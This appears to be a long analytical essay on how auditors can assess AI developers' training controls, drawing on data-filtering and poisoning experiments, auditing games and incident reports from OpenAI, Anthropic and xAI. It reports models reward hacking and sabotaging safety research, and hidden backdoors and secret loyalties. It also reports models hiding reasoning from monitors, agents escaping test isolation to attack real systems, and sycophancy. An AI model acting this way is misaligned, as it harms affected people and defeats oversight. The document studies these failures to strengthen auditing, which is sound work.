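Data filtering has some of the best experimental support of any training control. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could keep a model from learning about biological threats. They trained models of the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model learned from unfiltered data, and the others learned from filtered data.

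The filter first checked documents against a list of suspicious terms and kept those with fewer than two of them, about 92% of the main dataset. The strict version removed the rest. The milder version sent suspicious documents from the last phase of training to a classifier, which kept those only superficially related to the subject. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

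The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed subject. When the researchers scored each possible answer separately instead of showing the model a list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did not do measurably worse on unrelated subjects. The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with further training on about 300 million tokens of the removed material.

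A developer that ran this comparison could show an auditor what its filter had achieved, if its test was sound. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer on the original multiple-choice test would score 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A developer that used the original test could have seriously misjudged its filter, even with complete and accurate records of the scores.

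When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models still used it successfully. Sharkey and colleagues had predicted this limit for filters in general.

Another control failed, although a similar method had worked in an earlier experiment at Anthropic. O'Brien and colleagues wrote documents containing false information about the subject and added them to the last phase of training, hoping to make the models' ignorance more durable. The documents did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and training on them often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

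Filters have improved since then. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents, which suppresses unwanted abilities while preserving more of the model's other knowledge. The method worked better on larger models, but the largest one tested had only about 7 billion weights. According to the paper, the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

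The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weaker than commercial ones and had not been trained as chatbots, so an auditor can't use the results to judge how well a particular company's filter works. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering dangerous content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, how they removed it, or how they judged the filter's success.

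### Shaping tendencies through pretraining data

*Deep Ignorance* is about what a model knows, whereas the dose claim is about how an assistant tends to behave, which filtering may be less useful for changing. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving than models trained on unfiltered text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove, but that a model can become rude or too obliging without learning it from any particular document.

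Developers can still influence tendencies through pretraining. Pretraining data contains a lot of text about AI, including stories and essays in which it turns against people. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the concern that models could learn from this text to expect AI systems to act this way, and then do so themselves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varying only the text about AI. Adding documents in which AI behaves well reduced the rate of misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%, while removing documents in which it behaves badly reduced it only to 31%. The effects weakened after the later stages of training but did not disappear.

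This large effect suggests that adding good examples can change a tendency more than removing bad ones. But the study used a test written to measure the effect, and only models of one size. It also tested how a model behaves when told it is an AI assistant, so it's unclear whether the same method would change how often the model gives a dose.

### Training data with unexpected effects

In the filtering experiments, researchers could say in advance which behavior they hoped to change. But training data can also change behavior that seems unrelated to it. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) lists 90 datasets, drawn from five earlier studies, that had this effect.

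In the best-known case, from 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws and not telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about a fifth of a selected set of non-coding questions. An auditor who read the examples might well have predicted insecure code, but probably not the harmful answers to unrelated questions.

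According to *Emergent misalignment and emergent alignment*, a summary of the research, Betley and colleagues also built a dataset in which the user asks for insecure code for teaching purposes. Training on it produced none of the broader misbehavior. The two datasets differed in what the requests implied about the assistant's intentions. A scanner that looked only for security flaws would have flagged both, so an auditor could not have used it to tell which was more dangerous.

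Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a model can acquire a trait from training data in which a careful reader would find no sign of it. They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a fondness for a particular animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They then filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a "student" model on the remaining numbers, and the student acquired the trait. In some experiments, misaligned behavior passed to the student in the same way. The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same base model, or a very similar one. An auditor might therefore learn more from a record of which model wrote the data than from the data itself or the filter's logs.

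A very small amount of bad data can also be enough to give a model a hidden behavior. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted documents in pretraining data so that models would show such a behavior only after a particular phrase. About 250 documents were enough for models with up to 13 billion weights, according to Lamerton and Roger's summary in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). The number needed stayed roughly constant as the models and their datasets grew.

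An auditor would be very unlikely to find so few documents by sampling. If someone planted 250 documents in a dataset of 250 million, an auditor who read a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of seeing even one. Accountants can tolerate a few failures of a control because each unchecked invoice usually affects the accounts only by its own amount. Here, a filter that failed on one document in a million would let in enough to change the model. The experiment used a simple behavior that was easy to detect with the right phrase, so it doesn't show that 250 documents could make a commercial assistant careless about doses.

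Rewards in reinforcement learning can also have side effects. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, where a model earns a reward without doing the task properly, such as by making a program pass its tests without fixing the bug. They gave a model information about such tricks and then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic used for its products. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in other ways, sometimes trying to sabotage AI safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversations, but not when it worked on tasks as an agent. A developer that tested the model only in conversations would have had good safety training records and good test results for a misaligned model.

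MacDiarmid and colleagues found three remedies: stopping the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last remedy did not stop the cheating but largely prevented the wider misbehavior. It resembles the teaching condition in the insecure-code experiment, where a harmless reason for writing insecure code also prevented wider misbehavior. Because MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately taught the model about the tricks, their experiment shows that such misbehavior can arise in realistic training but not how often it does.

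### Predicting the effect from the data

Famous failures could lead an auditor to overestimate how unpredictable training is. A fairer test would show people some training data and ask them to predict its effects. Ye and colleagues ran this kind of test after using automated search to build 6,575 small datasets. Each contained about 150 requests and answers that looked like ordinary fine-tuning data but produced one of eight unrelated behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or talking as if it were the 19th century.

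The researchers then asked machine-learning experts to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviors each one would produce. The 21 experts whose answers counted were right 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because many datasets produced several of the behaviors. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time on the same datasets. Under a stricter rule that accepted only the behavior each dataset was designed to produce, the experts were right 21% of the time and the model 57%, while random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time.

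So an auditor who personally reads a sample of refusal examples would get little protection against side effects of this kind. A frontier model would do better, although its 86% is partly due to the answer it usually gave when it missed the intended behavior, "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets in the test happened to produce. *From Data to Behavior* (2026), published nine months earlier, concluded that neither people nor frontier models could effectively predict unintended behavior from training data. The newer result suggests that models are becoming useful for this task.

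Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for datasets whose effects were difficult to predict, so the experts' score doesn't show how often ordinary data would surprise an auditor. Many of the effects were modest, and some didn't recur when the researchers trained on the same data again. The search used a model with only 1.7 billion weights, but 72% of the datasets had the same effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which had 14 billion.

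Such side effects have also occurred in a commercial model. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 leaps forward* reports that Anthropic dropped a part of Claude Opus 4.7's training that covered business skills after finding that it had contributed to dishonesty.

### Auditing with and without the training data

Training data might help auditors decide what to test, even if they can't predict behavior from it. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes how an auditor can search or cluster the data to trace a suspicious behavior to its possible source. Researchers have tested the value of access to the data in auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden objective and another tries to discover it. These games measure whether auditors can find a behavior, not how precisely they can estimate its rate.

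In the first large auditing game, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to exploit supposed flaws in the software that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. They invented the flaws, so outsiders could not have known about them. Three of the four teams of auditors discovered the model's objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests.

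This is encouraging for process evidence, but four teams are too few to measure its value. The successful teams had both the training data and the weights, so the game doesn't show how much each helped. Searching the data was probably easier than it would be at a company, since the researchers had put the evidence there themselves. *Split Personality Training* (2026) shows how much an auditor can learn from the weights. Researchers gave a model from a later version of the game an additional "honest persona", which can report what the main model conceals. The persona detected the cheating with 96% accuracy.

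*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a newer set of games with many more models. It includes 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behavior. When it could only chat with the model, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The most effective tool raised this to 58%. It used a helper model to write many varied passages, which the audited model continued as plain text instead of in the usual chat format. Tools for inspecting the model's internal workings helped less.

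*AuditBench* shows that the usefulness of a test can depend on how the model was trained. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded on 83% to 87% of attempts with models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. The same tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations, and it brought almost no benefit when the researchers had also used their stronger method of training these models not to confess. An auditor with the developer's training records would know how a model had been trained and could choose tests accordingly. *AuditBench* doesn't test such process evidence directly, because none of its tools gave the investigator the training data.

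*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) proposes an audit that combines evidence from the development process with direct tests of behavior. An AI auditor receives the fine-tuning data and the model from before and after fine-tuning. It can look for suspicious patterns in the data, then question both models to see whether the fine-tuned one behaves differently.

Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned three sizes of the Chinese model Qwen 2.5 to favor a particular politician in certain narrow circumstances and otherwise behave normally. They then tried five ways of drawing out the behavior with prompts, varying what the auditor knew. All five failed when the auditor knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, and also when the auditor knew the circumstances that triggered it. When the auditor knew which politician the model favored, direct questions exposed the loyalty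 in 10% to 17% of attempts, depending on the size of the model. The other methods succeeded less consistently.

An auditor might have learned the politician's name from the training data. In a separate experiment, Lamerton and Roger had an AI reviewer rate 100 random conversations from each dataset for how concerning they were. Five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were planted when an eighth of the data was planted, and one of the three with the highest rating was planted when the share was about 3%. These samples are tiny, and 3% is a far larger share than 250 documents would be in a pretraining dataset. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a more sophisticated attacker could write training data that the reviewer would not notice.

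The auditor made 30 attempts with each method, regardless of how much they knew. Knowing the name made those attempts more productive, but it would not have justified making fewer. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 attempts will miss it about 4% of the time, and five attempts will miss it 59% of the time.

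## What incidents at AI developers show about their controls

Incidents at AI developers are useful evidence of how controls fail in practice, because experiments usually test one control at a time, while a company runs many at once and its employees can skip or overrule them. Sometimes the control that would have helped did not exist. In other cases it existed but was not designed to catch the problem, or it was well designed but staff did not carry it out. An auditor who inspects records has a good chance of noticing a skipped step, but won't find any record of a test that nobody thought of.

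### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The new version flattered users, and it also fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks before the release:

- Automated tests covered subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. The results generally looked good.
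- Safety evaluations could block a release, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users.
- In spot checks, experienced staff talked with the model. Some of them said that its behavior "felt" slightly off.
- In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new version so that OpenAI could compare it with the old one. They seemed to like it.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not yet made their work part of the release process. It weighed the testers' unease against the good results and went ahead with the release.

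An auditor who only checked whether staff had run the required tests would probably have found nothing wrong. An auditor who examined the design of the release gate could have compared its tests with the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy, and found that none of them measured it. Reviewing the training changes individually would have helped less, because each had looked beneficial on its own and OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the problem.

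An auditor who only tested behavior would have caught the problem by testing for sycophancy, but not by measuring how much users liked the answers. OpenAI's A/B tests relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added to training as a reward, so the tests were likely to miss the harm that reward had done.

OpenAI's monitoring after the release worked better. Within two days, staff could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. They edited the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, then restored the earlier model, which took about another day.

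### Changes to Grok's instructions

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave users answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification". According to the company's statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, someone had changed Grok's prompt in the early morning and "circumvented" the review process for such changes. The Decoder (2025) points out that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February.

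xAI had a review process, but someone could evidently change the live prompt without going through it. An auditor who sampled approved changes might have found every approval in order, because an unapproved change would not have been in the sample. To find the weakness, the auditor would have had to start with the changes that went live and look for an approval for each one. After the February incident, this would have been an obvious check to make.

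An auditor who only tested behavior on May 13 couldn't have found a fault that began on May 14, however large the test. Effective controls over changes would have given the auditor a reason to trust that the test results still applied the next day.

xAI responded partly by publishing Grok's prompts, as Newsday reported. Outsiders can now look for suspicious instructions, though they can't tell from the published text alone whether Grok is running it.

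### Errors in carrying out training

While testing early versions of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic found that they often obeyed system prompts telling them to do something harmful. According to the model's system card, a report on its testing and safety, Anthropic had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset containing harmful system prompts. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, wrote that the cause was at least partly "a typo in a configuration file". A colleague noticed the omission only after the tests had revealed a problem.

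An auditor could have found this error with little work by comparing the datasets Anthropic meant to use with those listed in the configuration file. An auditor who only tested behavior could have found the harmful obedience, as Anthropic did, but not its cause. But Anthropic did not think the missing data was the only cause, and it had to change its training in several ways to fix the problem. So an auditor who confirmed that the dataset was present still would not have known whether the model refused harmful instructions.

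The safety training for that generation of models also had a gap in its design. Anthropic later reported that nearly all of its training against harmful behavior had consisted of conversations in which the model had no tools. Even perfect records of that training would have been weak evidence about how the models behaved as agents, which use tools to carry out tasks.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed a later error that was harder to see from the outside. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read this "chain of thought" for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic tries to keep it from affecting the rewards in training, because a model that loses reward for revealing a bad plan may learn to hide the plan. This separation failed during the training of Claude Mythos Preview.

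*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that accidental training against the chain of thought (CoT) affected about 8% of training episodes. The same error had affected two earlier models, one of which also had a separate, much smaller error of the same kind. According to Redwood Research, someone who knew what to look for could probably have found the larger error by reading 100 random samples of the text that Anthropic's reward system received.

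Even a check of 60 samples, the number in the PCAOB's example, would have had less than a 1% chance of missing an error that affected 8% of samples. The smaller error affected fewer than 1 in 10,000 samples, so a check of 100 would have had less than a 1% chance of including it.

An auditor who only tested behavior would probably have missed both errors, because a model can give the same answers while revealing less of its reasoning. The effect of the errors is uncertain. Redwood Research suspects that Anthropic's models reveal less than OpenAI's, but doubts that these errors are the main reason.

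Anthropic also had to correct its description of another control. Three days after publishing the risk report, it clarified that it had red-teamed only one key component of its monitoring system.

### Test environments with an open connection

In 2026, safeguards around testing itself failed. Developers measure how well a model can hack by turning off some of the usual safeguards and letting it attack practice systems in an environment that is supposed to have no internet connection. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations' real systems during such tests. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helped run the tests, had left the environment connected to the internet. Better checks beforehand or live monitoring of the logs could have revealed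 the problem sooner.

OpenAI disclosed that a misconfigured test environment at Irregular had also let its models reach the internet. Both developers had relied on this outside company for the same control, so an auditor could not have treated their safeguards as independent.

An auditor who tested the controls could have found the open connection by trying to load a website from inside the environment. The instructions for the tests would have misled the auditor, because they stated that Claude had no internet access.

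Behavioral testing was unlikely to find the problem by chance. The three incidents involved 6 of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of those six. But when Anthropic set up a similar situation for its September assessment, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs.

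The second figure isn't an estimate of ordinary behavior, since the recreation was designed to provoke the model. But it shows how much more a well-chosen test can reveal than a large sample of other tests. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that couldn't be solved within the permitted limits and that gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real.

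The open connection only partly explained the incidents. In July, Anthropic described them as closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but by September it had concluded that the models tended to dismiss evidence that their targets were real, and took reckless actions to finish their tasks. An auditor who stopped after finding the misconfiguration would have missed these behaviors.

An earlier decision about training may have made Mythos 5 worse. Anthropic had trained two versions, one of which was trained to accept that a task was impossible instead of working around a legitimate obstacle. It released the version without this training, partly because employees found it more usable. That version had done slightly worse in alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. An auditor who read the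 records at the time would have seen that Anthropic had compared the two versions and had a plausible reason for its choice.

### Alerts before the attack on Hugging Face

In the largest incident, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test scored their work.

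OpenAI describes several earlier warnings in its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents getting forbidden access to the internet.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- On July 5, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. OpenAI shut the service down, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed testing on July 7. The events that led to the attack began the next day.

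The monitoring tool worked, but the company did not respond strongly enough. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand the message board's significance at the time.

An auditor testing controls probably wouldn't have found the previously unknown software flaws that the agents exploited. But the auditor could have traced the June alert from the monitoring tool to the decision to continue, and asked who had the authority to stop a test and what would lead them to do so. METR did not examine OpenAI's investigation process, so this account of the alerts comes only from OpenAI.

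An auditor who tested only released products would probably have missed the danger, because an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI's later experiments also suggest that its usual system prompt and other software can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during such tests.

OpenAI also found faults in the test and the training. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating or for probing the systems around them, and both became more common during the training that led to the research model. OpenAI discovered these trends by reviewing the models' reasoning after the attack, and an auditor with the same records might have found them earlier.

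### A problem that Anthropic caught

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff changed the training tasks and resumed training from a version saved before the model had learned these habits.

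This is good evidence that the company was willing to lose work when a control found a problem. An auditor should give it more weight than a policy that allows staff to discard training. But the chain-of-thought error also occurred in the same model's training, so the success of one control was weak evidence that another would work.

Anthropic later froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for faults, including opportunities to cheat. It put the flagged tasks back only after fixing them. Staff sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, and some faulty tasks raised no warning. An auditor could estimate how often staff wrongly dismissed warnings by rechecking a sample of the dismissed ones. The auditor would also need to sample tasks that raised no warning to find faults the review had missed.

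Anthropic also tested what might have happened without this control. It trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. The model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while none of the production models Anthropic tested did. This is much more direct evidence of the control's effect on behavior than a log of reviewed tasks would be. However, the experiment concentrated the faulty tasks, so it doesn't show what would happen if the control missed only a few.

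### Which controls failed, and how

| What happened | Controls |
|---|---|
| Missing | Release test for sycophancy at OpenAI; live monitoring of the hacking tests at Irregular |
| Badly designed | OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o; Anthropic's safety training without tools; Anthropic's pre-release alignment tests; OpenAI's isolation of its agents |
| Not carried out | xAI's review of a prompt change; Anthropic's use of its harmful-prompt dataset; the separation of reasoning from rewards; the isolation of test environments at Irregular |
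| Worked | OpenAI's monitoring after the GPT-4o release; its June alert; Anthropic's tests of early Claude Opus 4 versions; its February reversal of training |

Some of these labels are judgment calls. The table omits OpenAI's response to the June alert because OpenAI's report doesn't make clear whether staff misapplied a sound rule or had no adequate rule.

With simple checks, such as comparing two lists or trying a connection, an auditor could have identified all four controls that were not carried out. To find the controls that were missing or badly designed, the auditor would have had to ask what could go wrong that the developer had not considered. The GPT-4o case shows most clearly why good records are a poor reason to test less. OpenAI had run its planned checks and still released a model that behaved badly.

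Every control in the last row worked because people or software observed what a model was doing. This is partly due to the choice of cases, since a data filter that prevents a problem leaves the company with no incident to report. Even the February reversal became public only in August, in a post prompted by other failures.

For the same reason, these incidents can't show how often controls fail. To calculate a failure rate for xAI's prompt reviews, an auditor would need to know how many changes went live, including the unapproved ones. Anthropic reported searching about 481 million records and finding four incidents, including one it had missed in July. But many of those records came from work unrelated to hacking tests, so dividing four by 481 million would not give the failure rate of the isolation control.

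Hindsight also makes the auditor's task look easier than it was. After a typo is found, it is easy to name the check that would have exposed it, but an auditor would have had to choose that check from thousands of possible ones.

Companies that disclose more will also look worse than companies that say nothing. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for a May 2026 study that documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Outside investigators depend on this cooperation. METR acknowledged that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of its judgments in drafting and editing its report on OpenAI, though it stood by its conclusions.

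## Relying on the developer's own tests

In the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, every control that worked depended on people or software observing what a model did. Developers also observe a model's behavior when they run a test suite before release. The suite is a control because a model that fails it should not be released, and it also produces evidence about behavior in the form of recorded answers and scores. If an auditor may rely on any part of a developer's process and test less as a result, the test suite is the best candidate.

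The auditor still has only a record of the tests. To rely on it, they have to trust that the developer sent the right requests to the right version of the model, judged the answers correctly and handed over all the results.

### The criterion audit

Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, describe two ways to divide the work. (This is not the Lam who compared hospitals.) In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system. In indirect verification, the developer tests it and submits the results and records, and the auditor judges whether the developer did the work properly. An auditor can use either method or both in what the paper calls a criterion audit, an independent audit against a public list of requirements. Each requirement must be specific enough for the evidence to settle whether the system meets it. The auditor then publishes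 at least part of the result.

Lam and colleagues base their procedure on indirect verification, partly to limit cost, since an organization may use hundreds of algorithms and its internal audit team may have already tested many of them. They also argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be poor judges of how rigorous those tests were.

The second reason is weaker than the first. An auditor who designed a bad test may well fail to notice, but the developer has the same problem with its own tests and also has a product to sell. The auditor's independence from the tests matters most when the auditor's opinion is about the quality of the testing. If the opinion is about how the system behaves, the auditor's tests are evidence for it, and another reviewer can check them.

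The comparison with finance doesn't support purely indirect verification either. Lam and colleagues loosely model indirect verification on the attestation engagement in accounting, in which one party measures something and an auditor checks the measurement. An ordinary financial audit is an attestation engagement, and although the company prepares the accounts, the auditor still examines invoices and balances directly.

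Lam and colleagues used their method for audits under New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which requires an independent check for bias. The company calculates how often its tool selects people from different groups. The auditor reviews the choices behind the calculation, such as whether the data was suitable and whether the company should have counted interviews or job offers as success. The auditor also checks that someone at the company is responsible for the risk of bias and that the company has assessed that risk. Lam and colleagues regard these as prerequisites for a rigorous calculation, so they use process evidence to decide whether to believe a test result.

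To verify the result, the auditor might watch the company repeat the calculation during an interview. This counts as observation in the PCAOB's ranking of evidence, which is weaker than re-performance because the company still chooses the data and runs the code. The auditor could watch a correct calculation on a dataset that left out half the applicants.

Lam and colleagues concede that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. They also warn that little prevents AI auditors from making their audits easy to pass to win clients. They disclose a commercial interest of their own, as all of them work for a company that has used this method in paid audits since 2022.

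### Rules for using internal auditors' work

Financial auditors have long faced the same temptation, because many large companies employ internal auditors who have already tested the controls and some of the accounts. The PCAOB's AS 2605 in the United States and the IAASB's ISA 610 in many other countries govern how far an outside auditor may use that work.

Both standards require the outside auditor to assess the internal auditors' competence and objectivity. Evidence of competence includes their training, supervision and the quality of their working papers. Objectivity depends partly on whom they report to, since auditors who report to the board can criticize a manager more freely than those who report to that manager. ISA 610 also requires the outside auditor to assess whether the internal auditors work in a systematic and disciplined way, with quality control. If the internal auditors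 lack competence or objectivity, the outside auditor cannot use their work, even if it looks good.

Outside auditors still need to check the work of internal auditors who are competent and objective. ISA 610 requires the outside auditor to re-perform some of that work. Under AS 2605, the outside auditor tests some of it by examining either the same items or similar ones and comparing the results. The outside auditor must also do more of the work directly where the risk is higher or evaluating the evidence takes more judgment. For a small, low-risk matter, such as whether newly bought equipment exists, AS 2605 allows the outside auditor to decide that no direct test is necessary.

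The people who test an AI model often work closely with the people who train it. If the same team wrote the refusal examples and the test suite, an auditor should doubt the team's objectivity even if its members are honest and skilled, because they are likely to test for the problems they tried to fix.

Grading an AI model's answers can also take more judgment than confirming that a machine is in the warehouse. The dose claim is relatively simple to test, because an answer either states an amount for that person or it doesn't. Testing a claim that an assistant is honest takes much more judgment, so under the financial rules the auditor would rely less on the developer's results.

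### What METR asked developers in 2025

METR, the evaluator that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has also reviewed several developers' evidence about their own models. In 2025 it reviewed how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model for dangerous uses in biology and hacking to estimate the worst that others could do with it. METR reviewed the method, so in accounting terms it mainly examined the design of a control.

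For GPT-5, METR combined its own tests with written assurances from OpenAI. It used an AI to review the model's reasoning, partly to check whether the model was deliberately underperforming. It also asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist" of assumptions about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading.

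METR used a similar checklist for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and published the questions. Among other things, it asked Anthropic to confirm that:

- it had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability
- it had not penalized the model for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought
- it had never seen the model deliberately do badly on a test, and had run monitoring that should have detected this
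- METR's access was good enough to get roughly the best performance that Anthropic had seen

An auditor needs answers like these to interpret a test. A low score on a hacking test is reassuring only if the model used its full ability and had the right tools. Helping to interpret a completed test is one of the best uses of process evidence, but that evidence doesn't show that a smaller test would have been enough.

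Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers, but their standards do not let them substitute those statements for other evidence. METR's experience with Anthropic shows why. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic then revised parts of its own report.

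METR had also planned to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

### The sabotage risk review

In its pilot report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model that could contribute to a later catastrophe. METR read the unredacted report, a critical review by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from the company's alignment tests. METR considered the redactions in the public version reasonable. They were fairly small and covered details such as how Anthropic filters data and trains its models.

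METR had earlier measured how long a software task these models could complete, which gave it some direct evidence of its own. But it did not re-run the tests in the report, and it could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much the computing power behind its models had grown. METR considered testing Anthropic's monitoring software on its own collection of examples of models behaving badly, but decided against it after consulting Anthropic's researchers, because the examples did not closely match what the software was meant to detect.

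METR agreed that the risk was low but disagreed with parts of the argument. Its final review listed three significant issues and nine minor ones, down from six significant and 17 minor in an earlier draft. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might not be complex, because a model could learn not to mention it or could recognize a test without writing anything down. In that case, Anthropic's alignment tests would be less reliable than the report claimed.

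METR found this weakness by reasoning about the tests. It could not tell from the documents how much the results would change if the model recognized the tests, because only a different test could measure that.

### Reviews in 2026

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its evidence included a survey of employees who used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey provided little evidence about the risk, partly because the sample was too small, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative.

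METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had seen only the report. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Direct testing made up for the developer's weak evidence here, although access to more of the company's evidence had helped METR judge how weak the report was.

METR's own tests soon became less useful. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities from the results. It concluded that the model was roughly in line with the existing trend, and a small amount of information from Anthropic supported this. In September, METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks. It ran only a few tests itself, over ten business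 days.

Within three months, METR went from relying mostly on its own tests to relying mostly on the developer's. A financial auditor relies on internal auditors after finding their work good, but an AI auditor may come to rely on the developer because the model has become too capable for the auditor's own tests to measure. That doesn't show that the developer's tests are better. This problem applies much less to the dose claim, since an auditor can always write another question about medicine.

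Some reviewers have seen very little. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, relies solely on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described a different arrangement, in which a METR team was getting "employee-like" access so it could judge evidence the company didn't want to publish. The first large result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took eleven weeks and the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR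 held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

METR checked the company's trend line by analyzing the data in several ways. Anthropic combines its benchmark scores into an index, and METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. If METR had only repeated one calculation, it would not have learned that the data could support such different conclusions.

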